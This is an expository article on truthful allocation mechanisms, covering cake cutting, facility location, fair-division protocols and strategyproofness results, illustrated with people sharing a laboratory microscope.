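# Truthful allocation of a shared resource: cake cutting, single-facility location, and the choice to close or divide

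## Two models of a shared resource

Truthful allocation is the problem of dividing or placing a shared resource when only its users know what they need from it and some may lie to get more. It belongs to mechanism design, the part of economics and computer science that studies how to write rules for people who pursue their own interests. The problem has two classic models. In cake cutting, a rule divides the resource and gives each person their own part. In single-facility location, a rule picks one point on a line, such as the site of a library on a street, and everyone shares it. Some decisions, especially closing a resource for a time, have features of both models. A closure applies to everyone, as a library's site does, but it also takes particular hours away from particular people.

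### One machine, three decisions

A laboratory has one electron microscope, which runs from 8:00 to 18:00. The interval [0,1] represents this day, so an hour has length 0.1. Ada, Ben and Cleo share the microscope. Each knows when their own samples will be ready, but the laboratory's manager does not. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) describes almost the same situation, in which researchers share a computing server. At certain times the server is useless to a researcher, because of scheduling constraints or because they are waiting for experiments. Each researcher wants as much of the server's other time as possible.

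The manager might give each user exclusive hours or fix one time for everybody, such as a single daily run that processes all the samples together or one block of hours that the users share. The manager might also close the machine for part of the day, for maintenance or for lack of a technician. *Truthful Cake Sharing* (2021) models this last decision as a rule that opens at most a fraction α of the day to all users in common and keeps the rest closed. One application is setting the opening hours of a sports facility.

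Whichever decision it is, the manager has to ask the users. The users are the *agents*, and an agent's *report* is what she tells the manager. For example, Ada's entry "8:00 to 12:00" on the booking page is a report whether or not it is true. A *mechanism* is a fixed rule that turns the reports into an outcome, such as "start the run at the earliest time that anyone names".

### Dividing the hours

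In cake cutting, an agent's *valuation* assigns a number to every set of hours. It is derived from a value density, a function that gives how much she values the machine at each instant. The value of a set of hours is the area under this function over those hours, so values add up over separate hours and a single instant is worth nothing. The whole day is worth 1. For example, if Ada wants 8:00 to 12:00, Ben wants 10:00 to 14:00 and Cleo wants 16:00 to 18:00, and each values all the hours they want equally, then the hour from 8:00 is worth 1/4 to Ada and nothing to Cleo. These valuations are *piecewise uniform*, meaning that each agent's density is either zero or a single positive level. With a *piecewise constant* valuation, the density can take more than one positive level, so Ada might value the hour from 9:00 twice as much as the hour from 10:00.

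Suppose the manager gives Ada 8:00 to 11:00, Ben 11:00 to 14:00 and Cleo 16:00 to 18:00. Ada and Ben each get three of the four hours they want, and Cleo gets everything she wants. The allocation is *proportional*, which means that each of n agents receives at least 1/n of the whole by her own valuation. Here the threshold is 1/3, and the users get 3/4, 3/4 and 1. The allocation is also *envy-free*, which means that nobody prefers another's share. Ben, for example, would find only one useful hour in Ada's. Finally, it is *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other allocation helps one agent without hurting another. Any extra hour that Ada could use would have to come from Ben.

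The machine stands idle from 14:00 to 16:00. Cake-cutting models usually permit this by assuming *free disposal*, which means that a mechanism may leave part of the resource unallocated without penalty. Chen and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, an envy-free allocation need not be proportional. For example, if a manager shuts the machine all day, the allocation is envy-free because all the shares are equally worthless, but it isn't proportional. If the mechanism must allocate the whole day, envy-freeness does imply proportionality, because Ada values the n shares at 1 in total and her own at least as highly as any other, so hers is worth at least 1/n to her. *Truthful Fair Division without Free Disposal* (2018) studies mechanisms that must allocate the whole resource.

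A mechanism is *truthful*, or *strategyproof*, if no agent can do better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Suppose the manager gives each user the uncontested hours on her list and splits contested hours in proportion to the total hours each user requested. This rule is not truthful. Ada and Ben both want 10:00 to 12:00 and each requested four hours in total, so each gets one hour of that time. If Ada also falsely claims 14:00 to 16:00, which nobody else wants, her request grows to six hours against Ben's four, and her share of the contested time rises from 60 minutes to 72.

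*On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (Bu, Song and Tao, 2021) makes explicit that fairness is defined by reported valuations, while truthfulness also depends on true ones. A mechanism receives only reports, so it can be proportional or envy-free only with respect to them. Whether a lie benefits a user depends on that user's true valuation. If a mechanism is not truthful, users may have reason to misreport, and its fairness guarantee still applies only to the valuations they report.

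### Choosing one time for everybody

In the location model an agent has an ideal point and bears a *cost*. Procaccia and Tennenholtz, in *Approximate Mechanism Design Without Money*, take the cost to be plain distance: if agent i's ideal point is xᵢ and the mechanism chooses y, she pays |y − xᵢ| in inconvenience. Let the ideal times for the daily run be 9:00 for Ada, 10:00 for Ben and 17:00 for Cleo. The *social cost* of a run is the sum of the agents' costs, and the *max cost* is the cost of the worst-off agent. In hours:

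| Start of the run | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Social cost | Max cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| 13:00 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 | 4 |

The social cost is lowest at 10:00, the median of the three ideal times, and the max cost is lowest at 13:00, halfway between the earliest and the latest. A manager who cares about the total will therefore choose a different time from one who cares about the worst-off user, even with complete information.

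The *approximation ratio* of a mechanism is the largest value, over all inputs, of its cost divided by the lowest possible cost. On the input above, the rule "take the median" has a max cost of 7 hours, and the lowest possible is 4, which gives 7/4 = 1.75. The largest value over all inputs is 2, so the rule's approximation ratio is 2 for max cost. Its ratio for social cost is 1.

Truthfulness means the same as before, with cost in place of value. For every profile x of ideal points and every agent i, |f(x) − xᵢ| ≤ |f(x′) − xᵢ|, where f is the mechanism and x′ differs from x only in agent i's report. A mechanism is *group strategyproof* if no set of agents can all gain by misreporting together. It would fail this test if Ada and Ben could agree on false times that brought the run closer to both their ideal times. There are two standards for mechanisms that use chance. A mechanism is *universally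 truthful* if it is a lottery, fixed before the reports, over truthful deterministic rules. For example, if the manager draws a user by lot and starts the run at the time she reported, no user has a reason to lie under any draw. If a mechanism is only *truthful in expectation*, a lie may lower an agent's cost on some draws, but it never lowers her expected cost.

### Why the users do not simply pay

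Money would remove much of the difficulty. Under the midpoint rule, which puts the run at 13:00, Cleo can lie and report 18:00, which moves the run to 13:30, half an hour closer to the 17:00 she wants. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that a suitable charge would fix this. Each agent pays the distance between the time the rule chooses with her report and the time it would choose without her. Without Cleo the midpoint would be 9:30, so if she reports honestly she pays the equivalent of 3.5 hours and waits another 4, a total of 7.5. Whatever she reports, her payment is the distance from 9:30 to the chosen time and her wait is the distance from that time to 17:00, so the total is always at least the 7.5 hours between 9:30 and 17:00. She therefore can't do better by lying.

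In many settings nobody can impose such a charge. Procaccia and Tennenholtz cite the difficulty of secure payments on the internet, ethical objections in political decisions, and legal ones in organ donation. In the laboratory, the obstacle might be that research groups often cannot move grant money between themselves. A price per hour would also favour the group with the largest grant, which may not be the one that needs the microscope.

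### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Without money, the manager can influence the users only through the choice of outcome. If users may rank the outcomes in any order, this severely limits which rules can be truthful. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem concerns rules that accept every possible ranking of the alternatives from every agent, always select exactly one winner, and have at least three alternatives that can win. Every such rule that is truthful is a dictatorship, meaning that one fixed agent always gets her favourite among the possible winners. A dictatorship is truthful because the dictator has no need to lie and nobody else has any influence. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result for voting systems without chance, and Mark Satterthwaite published his own proof in 1975.

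The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* gives an example in which a voter benefits from lying under an ordinary voting rule. Fifteen voters rank four alternatives, which can be read as four possible days for a maintenance closure. A voter's first choice gets 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the last 1. When everyone votes honestly, day z wins with 52 points and day x comes second with 51. One voter's true order is y, x, z, w. If she instead submits x, y, w, z, then x gains a point and z loses one, so x, which she prefers to z, wins by 52 to 51.

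The theorem does not apply when there are only two alternatives, and majority voting is then truthful. The users can therefore vote on whether to close the machine at noon without anyone gaining by misreporting a preference. If the ballot has a third option, such as closing at 16:00 or dividing the hours instead of closing, truthfulness is no longer guaranteed unless the manager knows some limits on what the users might want.

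Truthfulness matters for the microscope because lying there is easy. The three colleagues know each other's habits, and one of them can see without any computation that they should name a later hour than they mean. Truthfulness may deserve less weight with a large electorate and a complicated rule. A liar needs to know a good deal about the other reports, and for some voting rules, finding a profitable lie is computationally intractable in the worst case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also mentions experimental evidence that such complexity protects a rule in practice.

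### Two restrictions, two histories

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply to either model because both restrict the preferences an agent can have. In the location model preferences are *single-peaked*: an agent has one best point and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it in either direction. This excludes only two of the six ways to rank 9:00, 13:00 and 17:00, the two that put 13:00 last. The economist Duncan Black introduced the idea in 1948, and *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits him with being the first to show that the median rule is truthful. Black also showed that, with an odd number of voters, the median peak beats every other alternative in a majority vote. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (1980), Moulin called the theorem's assumptions "too demanding". For the case where each agent reports only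 her peak, he described all the rules that are truthful and efficient and treat agents alike.

*Single-dipped* preferences, the reverse of single-peaked ones, matter for closures. An agent with these preferences has one worst point and likes outcomes more the further they lie from it. Ben, whose samples spoil if the machine stops at 10:00, may want a maintenance stop as far from 10:00 as possible. *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) surveys the same preference under the name "obnoxious facilities", such as a waste plant that everyone wants far from home.

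Cake cutting restricts preferences in another way. An agent cares only about her own share, so Cleo does not care which other agent gets the morning, and her values for separate hours add up. Bu and colleagues proved that even with these restrictions and only two agents, no deterministic mechanism is both truthful and proportional for piecewise constant valuations. This is why most positive results concern piecewise uniform valuations or narrower classes.

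In the introduction to Barbanel's *The Geometry of Efficient Fair Division*, Alan Taylor traces the mathematics of fair division to the Polish mathematicians Hugo Steinhaus, Stefan Banach and Bronisław Knaster in the early 1940s. Two people can divide a cake if one cuts and the other chooses, and Steinhaus seems to have been the first to ask what three people should do. MacTutor's online biography *Hugo Dyonizy Steinhaus* dates the problem to 1944, when he was hiding from the German occupation, and says he wanted the division to be envy-free as well as proportional. Taylor traces the question about envy to a 1959 book by George Gamow and Marvin Stern, and his chronology is more detailed and probably more reliable. The early procedures gave each participant a strategy that guaranteed her a fair share even if all the others conspired against her. Such a procedure protects an honest participant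 from loss, but someone may still be able to gain by lying.

### Less than the best, in exchange for honesty

In a paper first presented in 2009, Procaccia and Tennenholtz proposed working with these limits by giving up the optimum on purpose, choosing a truthful mechanism that needs no payments, and reporting the loss as an approximation ratio. Economists had long studied truthful rules without money, but they usually judged outcomes by yes-or-no properties such as Pareto optimality, which do not measure how far a rule falls short of the best outcome. Computer scientists measured the shortfall, but they nearly always assumed payments, and they mostly settled for approximation because the best outcome was too hard to compute. In the location model, the best outcome for max cost is easy to compute, since it is the midpoint of two numbers, and approximation is needed only because agents will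 lie about those numbers.

A microscope manager who cares about the worst-off user can replace the midpoint rule with the median rule and guarantee that the longest wait is at most twice the shortest achievable one. Procaccia and Tennenholtz proved that no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a smaller factor. But the ratio is a coarse measure. The rule "start at the earliest time that anyone names" is also truthful and has the same ratio of 2 for max cost, yet in the example Cleo waits eight hours under it, compared with seven under the median rule, and its social cost is higher.

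They limited the proposal to problems that have reasonable truthful mechanisms, so they began with single-peaked preferences. Cake cutting allows a similar concession on a fairness guarantee instead of a cost. Bu and colleagues call an allocation α-approximately proportional if each of the n agents gets at least α/n of the whole by her own valuation. Their impossibility result still holds when α is close enough to 1, so a small concession does not help.

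## Fair division protocols and how to cheat them

The early fair-division procedures are protocols in which users mark, cut and choose parts of the resource step by step, without having to write down a complete valuation. The simplest is *cut and choose*, for two people. The cutter divides the day into two parts that she values equally, and the chooser takes the part he prefers. Brânzei (2015), in *Computational Fair Division*, finds the procedure in Hesiod's *Theogony*, where Prometheus and Zeus quarrel over a pile of meat.

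The cutter gets half of the day by her own valuation whichever part the chooser takes, and the chooser gets at least half by his. With two agents and nothing left over, neither agent envies the other, because someone who values their own part at half or more cannot value the other part more highly.

### Even–Paz: a fair share for any number of agents

Shimon Even and Azaria Paz published a proportional protocol for n agents in 1984. It is easiest to describe when n is a power of two.

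1. Each agent marks the point that splits the cake into two parts of equal value to her.
2. The protocol cuts at the mark that is n/2-th from the left. The agents who made the first n/2 marks will share the left part, and the others will share the right part.
3. Each group repeats the procedure on its own part. An agent who is alone with a part keeps it.

Suppose Dan joins the three microscope users. Ada still wants 8:00 to 12:00, Ben 10:00 to 14:00 and Cleo 16:00 to 18:00, while Dan wants 8:00 to 10:00 and 15:00 to 18:00. Their halfway marks are 10:00 (Ada), 12:00 (Ben), 15:30 (Dan) and 17:00 (Cleo), so the protocol cuts at 12:00. On the left part, Ada marks 10:00 and Ben 11:00, so Ada gets 8:00 to 10:00 and Ben gets 10:00 to 12:00. On the right part, Dan marks 16:30 and Cleo 17:00, so Dan gets 12:00 to 16:30 and Cleo gets the rest. By their own valuations, Ada and Ben each receive 1/2,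 Dan 3/10 and Cleo 3/4, all more than the 1/4 each was entitled to.

The protocol is proportional because every group of k agents always holds a part that each member values at k/n or more. This is true at the start, when k = n. Each agent who goes left made a mark at or before the cut, so she values the left part at no less than half of what the group had, and likewise for those who go right. Half the agents therefore share at least half the value, and an agent who ends up alone has at least 1/n.

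However, Dan envies Ada, because her two morning hours are worth 2/5 to him and his own share is worth 3/10. The protocol allows this because once the groups separate, nobody compares their share with shares in the other group.

### Selfridge–Conway: no envy among three

John Selfridge and John Conway independently found an envy-free protocol for three agents in the 1960s. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo have new projects and value three blocks of the day as shown below, with each agent's value spread evenly within a block. The values come from an example in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026). The agents' totals differ, but this doesn't matter because each agent compares only their own values.

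| | Morning | Midday | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 5 |

1. Ada cuts the day into three blocks that she values equally, which are the three in the table.
2. Ben trims his favourite block until it ties with his second favourite. He sets aside the first half of the afternoon, so that the remaining half is worth 2 to him, as much as midday.
3. Cleo chooses a block, then Ben, then Ada. If Cleo leaves the trimmed block, Ben must take it. Here Cleo takes it, because it is worth 2.5 to her, Ben takes midday and Ada the morning.
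4. Whichever of Ben and Cleo did not get the trimmed block, in this case Ben, cuts the trimmings into three parts of equal value to him. The holder of the trimmed block chooses first, then Ada, then the person who cut.

In step 3 nobody envies anyone. Cleo chose first, one of Ben's two favourites was still available when he chose, and Ada has a whole block. In step 4 Cleo chooses before Ada and may take a part of the trimmings that Ada would have liked. Ada still does not envy her, because even with all the trimmings Cleo would only have rebuilt the afternoon block, which Ada values no more than the morning she already has. The protocols for larger groups rely on advantages of this kind, which hold however the remainder is divided.

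### Counting questions

To compare protocols, researchers count the questions they put to the agents. In the *Robertson–Webb model*, which Jack Robertson and William Webb introduced in the 1990s, a protocol may ask only two kinds:

- An *evaluation query* names an interval [x, y] and asks agent i for its value to her, Vᵢ([x, y]).
- A *cut query* names a starting point x and a value α, and asks her for a point y with Vᵢ([x, y]) = α.

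An arbitrary valuation might take infinitely many numbers to write down, so a protocol has to work from a finite sample of it. Cut and choose takes two queries, one asking the cutter to mark her halfway point and one asking the chooser to value the part to its left. In Even–Paz, every agent makes one mark in each of log₂ n rounds, so the protocol uses O(n log n) queries, meaning at most a constant times n log n. Jeff Edmonds and Kirk Pruhs proved that no deterministic proportional protocol can have a lower order of growth.

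Their bound counts both kinds of query together. Even and Paz had conjectured that the number of cuts alone would also have to grow faster than n, and Robertson and Webb wrote in 1998 that they would bet against a substantial improvement. *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake* (Arndt, Im and colleagues, 2026) refuted the conjecture with a proportional protocol that uses O(n) cuts but O(n²) evaluations.

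### The falling cost of envy-freeness

Envy-freeness turned out to be far harder. In 1995 Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first envy-free protocol that works for any number of agents, n. It always ends, but the number of queries depends on the valuations and has no bound in terms of n alone. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first such bound in 2016, a tower of six n's, or n^(n^(n^(n^(n^n)))). For three agents, the top three levels alone equal about 7.6 trillion, which is the exponent for the next level down.

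*Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) traces much of this complexity to conflicts between pairs of agents. The 2016 protocol divides the cake a little at a time, and it sometimes has to allocate one of these partial divisions differently to help a particular pair. Two pairs may need the same division allocated in incompatible ways, so Aziz and Mackenzie's protocol generates an enormous number of them. If only a few partial divisions can help a pair, Ye and Bai's protocol discards those in advance and handles the pair another way. A polynomial number is then enough for the other pairs. This left an exponential complexity in a trimming routine taken from the 2016 protocol.

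*Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, October 2026) removed that drawback by using randomness. Its protocol samples random points of the cake and retries when a step fails. Every allocation it returns is exactly envy-free, and only the running time is random. *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption* (Psomas, October 2026) gave a deterministic protocol that needs more queries than Ye and Bai's, but its description and proof fit in a few pages. Aziz adopted this protocol's organisation in November.

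| Protocol | Date | Upper bound on queries |
|---|---|---|
| Aziz and Mackenzie | 2016 | a tower of six n's |
| Sokolov | 2023 | roughly n to the power 8n² |
| Ye and Bai | September 2026 | 2ⁿ times a polynomial in n |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki | October 2026 | n³⁰ times logarithmic factors, on average |
| Aziz | November 2026 | O(n⁶ log n) |

The best general lower bound, which Ariel Procaccia proved in 2009, is of order n².

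### How the November protocol works

Aziz keeps an envy-free allocation of part of the cake and works on the unallocated rest, the *residue*. One agent *dominates* another if she prefers her own share to the other's by at least her value of the whole residue. She would then feel no envy even if the other agent received all of it. The protocol repeats these steps:

1. A fixed agent cuts the residue into n pieces that she values equally. A trimming routine shortens some of them and gives each agent a different piece without causing envy. At least one piece stays whole.
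2. If everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it, the outsiders leave with their shares and the group divides the residue among its own members.
3. Otherwise the protocol looks for an agent who is ahead of someone she does not yet dominate. To create such a lead, it may pass the new pieces around a circle of agents, which can cause slight envy.
4. A repair step adds a nearly equal portion of the residue to every share, together with small buffers. It then trims again, and the cuts remove the envy by using up only buffers. Hardly any residue is left, so the lead from step 3 has become a domination.

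There are at most n² ordered pairs of agents, and dominations persist, so the repairs must end. In the three-agent example, the first trim gives the same result as step 3 of Selfridge–Conway. The residue is the first half of the afternoon, which is worth 1/2 to Ada, 2 to Ben and 2.5 to Cleo. Ada already dominates Cleo, because she values her morning at 1 and Cleo's piece and the residue at 1/2 each. Ben does not yet dominate Ada, because he values his piece at only 1 more than hers and the residue at 2. After one repair, the residue is worth at most 1/36 to Ben, so he dominates Ada. Cleo also dominates Ada, so she and Ben can leave Ada the rest.

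The difficult part is the trimming, because it depends on who should hold which piece, and there are n! possible assignments. Given a correct assignment, the protocol could start from a high estimate of what each agent will receive and lower the estimates until they settled at the right values. Aziz runs this calculation for all n! assignments at once. To keep the number of queries small, the protocol rounds the points at which the calculations need answers, so that they can all use one table of answers. It then takes the median estimate for each agent, which is never above the true value, and a test either confirms the medians or identifies an agent whose median is too low. A correct assignment never underestimates what an agent will receive, so every assignment whose estimate for that agent is at or below the median must be wrong. This eliminates at least half of the remaining assignments,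 so the search ends after O(n log n) tests.

The main theorem, with a bound of O(n⁷ log n), has a computer-checked proof in Lean, and an appendix lowers the exponent to six by grouping the trims that share a cutter. These bounds count only questions, not calculation. Keeping track of n! assignments may take a factorial number of arithmetic operations, and n! is about 2.4 quintillion for 20 agents. Mackenzie and Suzuki's protocol has a higher published bound on questions, but its expected amount of calculation is also polynomial.

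### A profitable lie

These guarantees protect honest agents, but an agent can still gain by lying, even in cut and choose. Suppose Ada cuts and Ben chooses. Ada values the whole day evenly, and Ben wants only [0, 0.2], the hours from 8:00 to 10:00. If Ada cuts honestly at 0.5, Ben takes the left part and she gets 0.5. If she cuts at 0.11, just after 9:00, the left part is worth 0.11/0.2 = 0.55 to Ben and the right part 0.45. He still takes the left part, and Ada gets 0.89. Ben now gets slightly more than half of what he wanted instead of all of it. He cannot gain by lying in response, because he moves last and can do no better than take the part he prefers.

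To gain from lying, Ada needs to know only the point that splits Ben's valuation in half, which is 0.1, and she must cut to the right of it. If she cut at 0.09, the left part would be worth only 0.45 to Ben, so he would take the right part and leave her with 0.09. A wrong guess about his needs is just as bad for her. If Ben values the day evenly, the cut at 0.11 leaves her with 0.11. Suppose she thinks Ben's halfway point is 0.1 with probability p, and that otherwise he values the day evenly. The lie then gives her 0.89p + 0.11(1 − p) on average, which exceeds the 0.5 she gets by cutting honestly only if p is above 1/2.

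Even–Paz has the same weakness. In the four-user example, Dan's last mark at 16:30 gave him 90 minutes of useful time. If he knows that Cleo will mark 17:00, he can mark 16:59 and get 119 minutes. *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* (Menon and Larson, 2017) modifies the protocol to limit such gains. With two agents, no lie can raise an agent's share by more than 1/4 of the cake's value, compared with the 0.39 that Ada gained above. With three agents, the limit is much weaker, at 5/9.

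Another response is to accept that agents will lie and ask what happens when they all lie well. In *An Algorithmic Framework for Strategic Fair Division*, Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues (2013) assume that everyone knows everyone's valuation. In cut and choose, Ada then cuts at exactly 0.1, and in equilibrium Ben breaks the tie by taking the part that she likes less. She gets 0.9 and he gets exactly half by his own valuation, so the outcome is still proportional and envy-free. They found that every proportional protocol built from cutting and choosing remains at least approximately proportional in equilibrium. It may not remain envy-free, and they constructed an equilibrium of Selfridge–Conway in which one agent envies another. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, although three colleagues who share a microscope may come close to it.

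*Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) weakens the demand for honesty. It forbids only lies that improve an agent's best or worst possible outcome. Cut and choose fails even this test, since an honest cutter never gets more than 0.5 of the cake's value and a dishonest one may get 0.89. But there is a proportional mechanism that passes the test and allocates the whole cake.

### Truthful protocols are dictatorships

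No redesign within the query model can remove the problem altogether. David Kurokawa, John Lai and Ariel Procaccia had already shown that a truthful protocol cannot be envy-free if its number of queries is bounded by a function of n. Under Aziz's protocol, therefore, some agent can gain by lying in some situation. *A Dictatorship Theorem for Cake Cutting*, by Brânzei and Miltersen, went further by dropping the limit on queries. It considered deterministic protocols and *hungry* agents, who attach positive value to every interval, however short.

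- With two hungry agents, every truthful protocol is a dictatorship: one fixed agent receives the entire cake, whatever the valuations.
- With three or more hungry agents, every honest run of a truthful protocol leaves at least one agent with nothing.

Brânzei gives examples to show why the theorem's conditions matter. The agents must make all the cuts. If the protocol may cut the cake itself, it can give the first half of the day to Ada and the second to Ben without asking them anything, which is truthful but not a dictatorship. The agents must also be hungry. Suppose Ada cuts the day into two parts she values equally. If both parts have some value to Ben, he gets everything, and if one is worthless to him, Ada gets that part. Neither can gain by lying, and Ada sometimes gets half, but only when Ben is not hungry. With three agents, the conclusion cannot be strengthened to dictatorship.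 Suppose Ada cuts the day in two, Ben chooses a part and Cleo takes the other. Ben and Cleo have no reason to lie, and neither does Ada, because she gets nothing whatever she answers.

For the proof, suppose a truthful protocol gives every agent something in at least one honest run. The protocol may depend on the exact clock times of the marks, but Brânzei and Miltersen show how to convert it into a truthful one that does not depend on them. In the converted protocol, the same reported values always give the same intervals, counted from the left, to the same agents. Say Ada makes the first cut and receives the second interval. She would still receive it if the marks were placed so that it covered nearly the whole day, as long as the reported values stayed the same. She cannot move the others' marks herself, but truthfulness has to hold whatever the others do. They might answer honestly after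 an honest first cut, but respond to a particular false one with answers that stretch her interval. Ada would then gain by lying, so the protocol cannot be truthful.

This proof depends on the agents answering in steps, so that the others can hear Ada's first answer before they give theirs. It also requires the protocol to be deterministic. Brânzei and Miltersen describe a randomised protocol in which each agent first marks off many small cells of equal value to her. The protocol uses these marks to find n pieces that everyone values at between 1/n − ε and 1/n + ε, for any chosen ε > 0, and assigns them at random. Each agent gets 1/n of the cake's value on average, whatever the pieces are, so lying cannot raise her expected value. The protocol is therefore truthful in expectation, and it uses O(n²/ε) queries.

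A mechanism can also have all agents report their whole valuations simultaneously. No agent can then respond to another's answer, and the dictatorship theorem does not apply.

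## Truthful division when agents want only certain parts

An agent with a piecewise uniform valuation only needs to list start and end times to report it in full. For this case, Chen and colleagues found a deterministic mechanism that is truthful, envy-free, proportional and Pareto optimal for any number of agents.

Under a simpler rule, the manager marks every start and end time on the users' lists and splits each resulting interval equally, always giving the left part to the same user. Each user gets exactly a fair share of the hours on her list, but a user can sometimes gain by lying. Suppose Ada wants 8:00 to 13:00, Ben wants the whole day, and Ada always gets the left part. If she is honest, she gets 8:00 to 10:30 and 13:00 to 15:30, and the second stretch is useless to her. If she claims the whole day, there is only one interval to split, and she gets 8:00 to 13:00, which is everything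 she wants.

### The lowest average goes first

Chen and colleagues' mechanism works in rounds:

1. For every set of remaining agents, measure how much of the remaining time at least one member wants, and divide this length by the number of members.
2. Take the set with the lowest average.
3. Give each member exactly that length of time, made up only of time she wants.
4. Remove these agents and all the time that any of them wants, and repeat with the others.

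Time that nobody wants stays idle. Suppose Ada now wants [0, 0.3], which is 8:00 to 11:00, Ben wants [0, 0.5], which is 8:00 to 13:00, and Cleo wants the whole day. The first round compares seven sets:

| Set | Length that at least one member wants | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ada | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cleo | 1 | 1 |
| Ada and Ben | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Ada and Cleo | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ben and Cleo | 1 | 0.5 |
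| All three | 1 | 0.33 |

Ada and Ben have the lowest average, so they get 0.25 each, for example 8:00 to 10:30 for Ada and 10:30 to 13:00 for Ben. Cleo then gets the whole afternoon, a length of 0.5. The group with the lowest average has the least time per person. Ada and Ben can use only the same five hours, and serving them first stops Cleo, who can also use the afternoon, from taking part of their morning.

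Suppose Ben tries to get more by reporting [0, 0.6], as if he could use the machine until 14:00. The average for Ada and Ben rises to 0.3, which ties with Ada's average on her own. However the manager breaks the tie, Ada now gets 8:00 to 11:00 and Ben gets 11:00 to 14:00. Ben can't use his last hour, so he gets 0.2 instead of 0.25, a loss of half an hour.

### Why the split is always feasible

For an arbitrary set of agents, step 3 may be impossible. If one agent wants [0, 0.2] and another wants [0.3, 0.7], their average is 0.3, but the first agent wants only 0.2 in total. Chen and colleagues prove that this never happens to the set with the lowest average. They treat time as a fluid that flows through pipes from a source to a sink:

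- A pipe runs from the source to each interval between consecutive marks, with a capacity equal to the interval's length.
- A pipe of unlimited capacity runs from each interval to every agent in the set who wants it.
- A pipe runs from each agent to the sink, with a capacity equal to the set's average.

For Ada and Ben, the source can send up to 0.3 through the interval from 8:00 to 11:00 and up to 0.2 through the interval from 11:00 to 13:00. Ada can receive flow only from the first interval, and Ben can receive it from both. If the first interval sends 0.25 to Ada and 0.05 to Ben, and the second sends all of its 0.2 to Ben, both pipes to the sink are full. This flow gives an allocation in which each agent gets as much of each interval as flows to them.

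The max-flow min-cut theorem guarantees that such a flow exists, because the largest possible flow equals the smallest total capacity whose removal separates the source from the sink. The flow could fall short only if the members of some smaller group, taken together, wanted less time than the sum of their quotas. That group would then have a lower average than the whole set, which contradicts the choice of the set.

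The network also lets the manager find a set with the lowest average without checking every set, which matters because twenty agents form more than a million sets. She first searches for the largest equal quota that the pipes can deliver to every agent. If she then raises the quota slightly, she can identify a set with the lowest average from the bottleneck in the network. The running time is therefore polynomial.

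### Why the result is fair and efficient

The averages never fall from one round to the next. If the second group had a lower average than the first, the two groups together would have had a lower average than the first group alone, and the mechanism would have chosen them together in the first round. Agents who leave later therefore get at least as much time as those who leave earlier.

So nobody envies anyone. Ada does not envy Ben, because he left in the same round with the same length of time. Cleo does not envy either of them, because they left earlier with no more time than she has. Ada does not envy Cleo, who has twice as many hours, because the first round removed everything Ada wanted, so Cleo's hours are useless to Ada.

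Every part of the day that somebody wants goes to someone who wants it, so envy-freeness implies proportionality here, as it does when a mechanism must allocate the whole day. The allocation is Pareto optimal because the agents' useful time adds up to all the time that anyone wants, so one agent can gain useful time only if another loses some.

### Why lying does not pay

With two agents, each gets the time that only she claims, and the mechanism divides the time both claim so that their totals are as equal as possible. If Ada falsely claims an hour that Ben does not claim, she gets that useless hour and can lose up to half an hour of the time both claim. If she conceals an hour that only she wants, she loses that hour and gains at most half an hour of the time both claim.

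When the manager split contested hours in proportion to the users' requests, Ada gained by also claiming 14:00 to 16:00. Under Chen and colleagues' mechanism, she loses an hour by telling the same lie. If she wants 8:00 to 12:00 and Ben wants 10:00 to 14:00, she gets three useful hours by reporting honestly. With the false claim, she gets 8:00 to 10:00 and 14:00 to 16:00, and only the first two hours are useful to her.

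For any number of agents, suppose first that Ben belongs to the first group to leave when everyone is honest, and that each member of this group gets a length a. If he lies, there are two cases:

- *The lowest average falls below a.* Ben must belong to the new first group, because he cannot change the average of a set without him. He then gets less than a.
- *The lowest average is a or more.* Every agent now gets at least a, because later averages are no lower. The other members of Ben's original group are honest, so all their time comes from the time that this group wants. At most a is left there for Ben, and he has no use for anything else.

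Cleo belongs to a later group. She can enter the first round by lying only if the lie puts her in a set whose average is no higher than the lowest average, and she would then get no more than she gets by waiting. If she lies and the first group still leaves as before, the same argument applies to the next round.

Aziz and Ye (2013), in *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations*, strengthened this result by proving that the mechanism is group strategyproof in a strong sense: no set of agents can misreport together so that one gains and none loses.

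### Equal hours and equal budgets

The mechanism equalises hours as far as the agents' wants allow, but not the fraction of each agent's wants that it meets. In the example, Ada and Ben each get two and a half hours, which is five sixths of what Ada wants but half of what Ben wants. A manager who cares about this fraction might prefer to give Ben three hours and Ada two.

Aziz and Ye also showed that the mechanism maximises the product of the agents' values and gives the same result as a market in which everyone has an equal budget. Suppose each user has 10 tokens, which are worthless except for buying hours. If a morning hour costs 4 tokens and an afternoon hour costs 2, Ada and Ben can each buy two and a half hours before 13:00. Cleo can use any hour, so she buys the five cheaper ones in the afternoon. At these prices, demand equals supply. Both the market and the round-by-round procedure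 can be extended to piecewise constant valuations, but neither extension is truthful.

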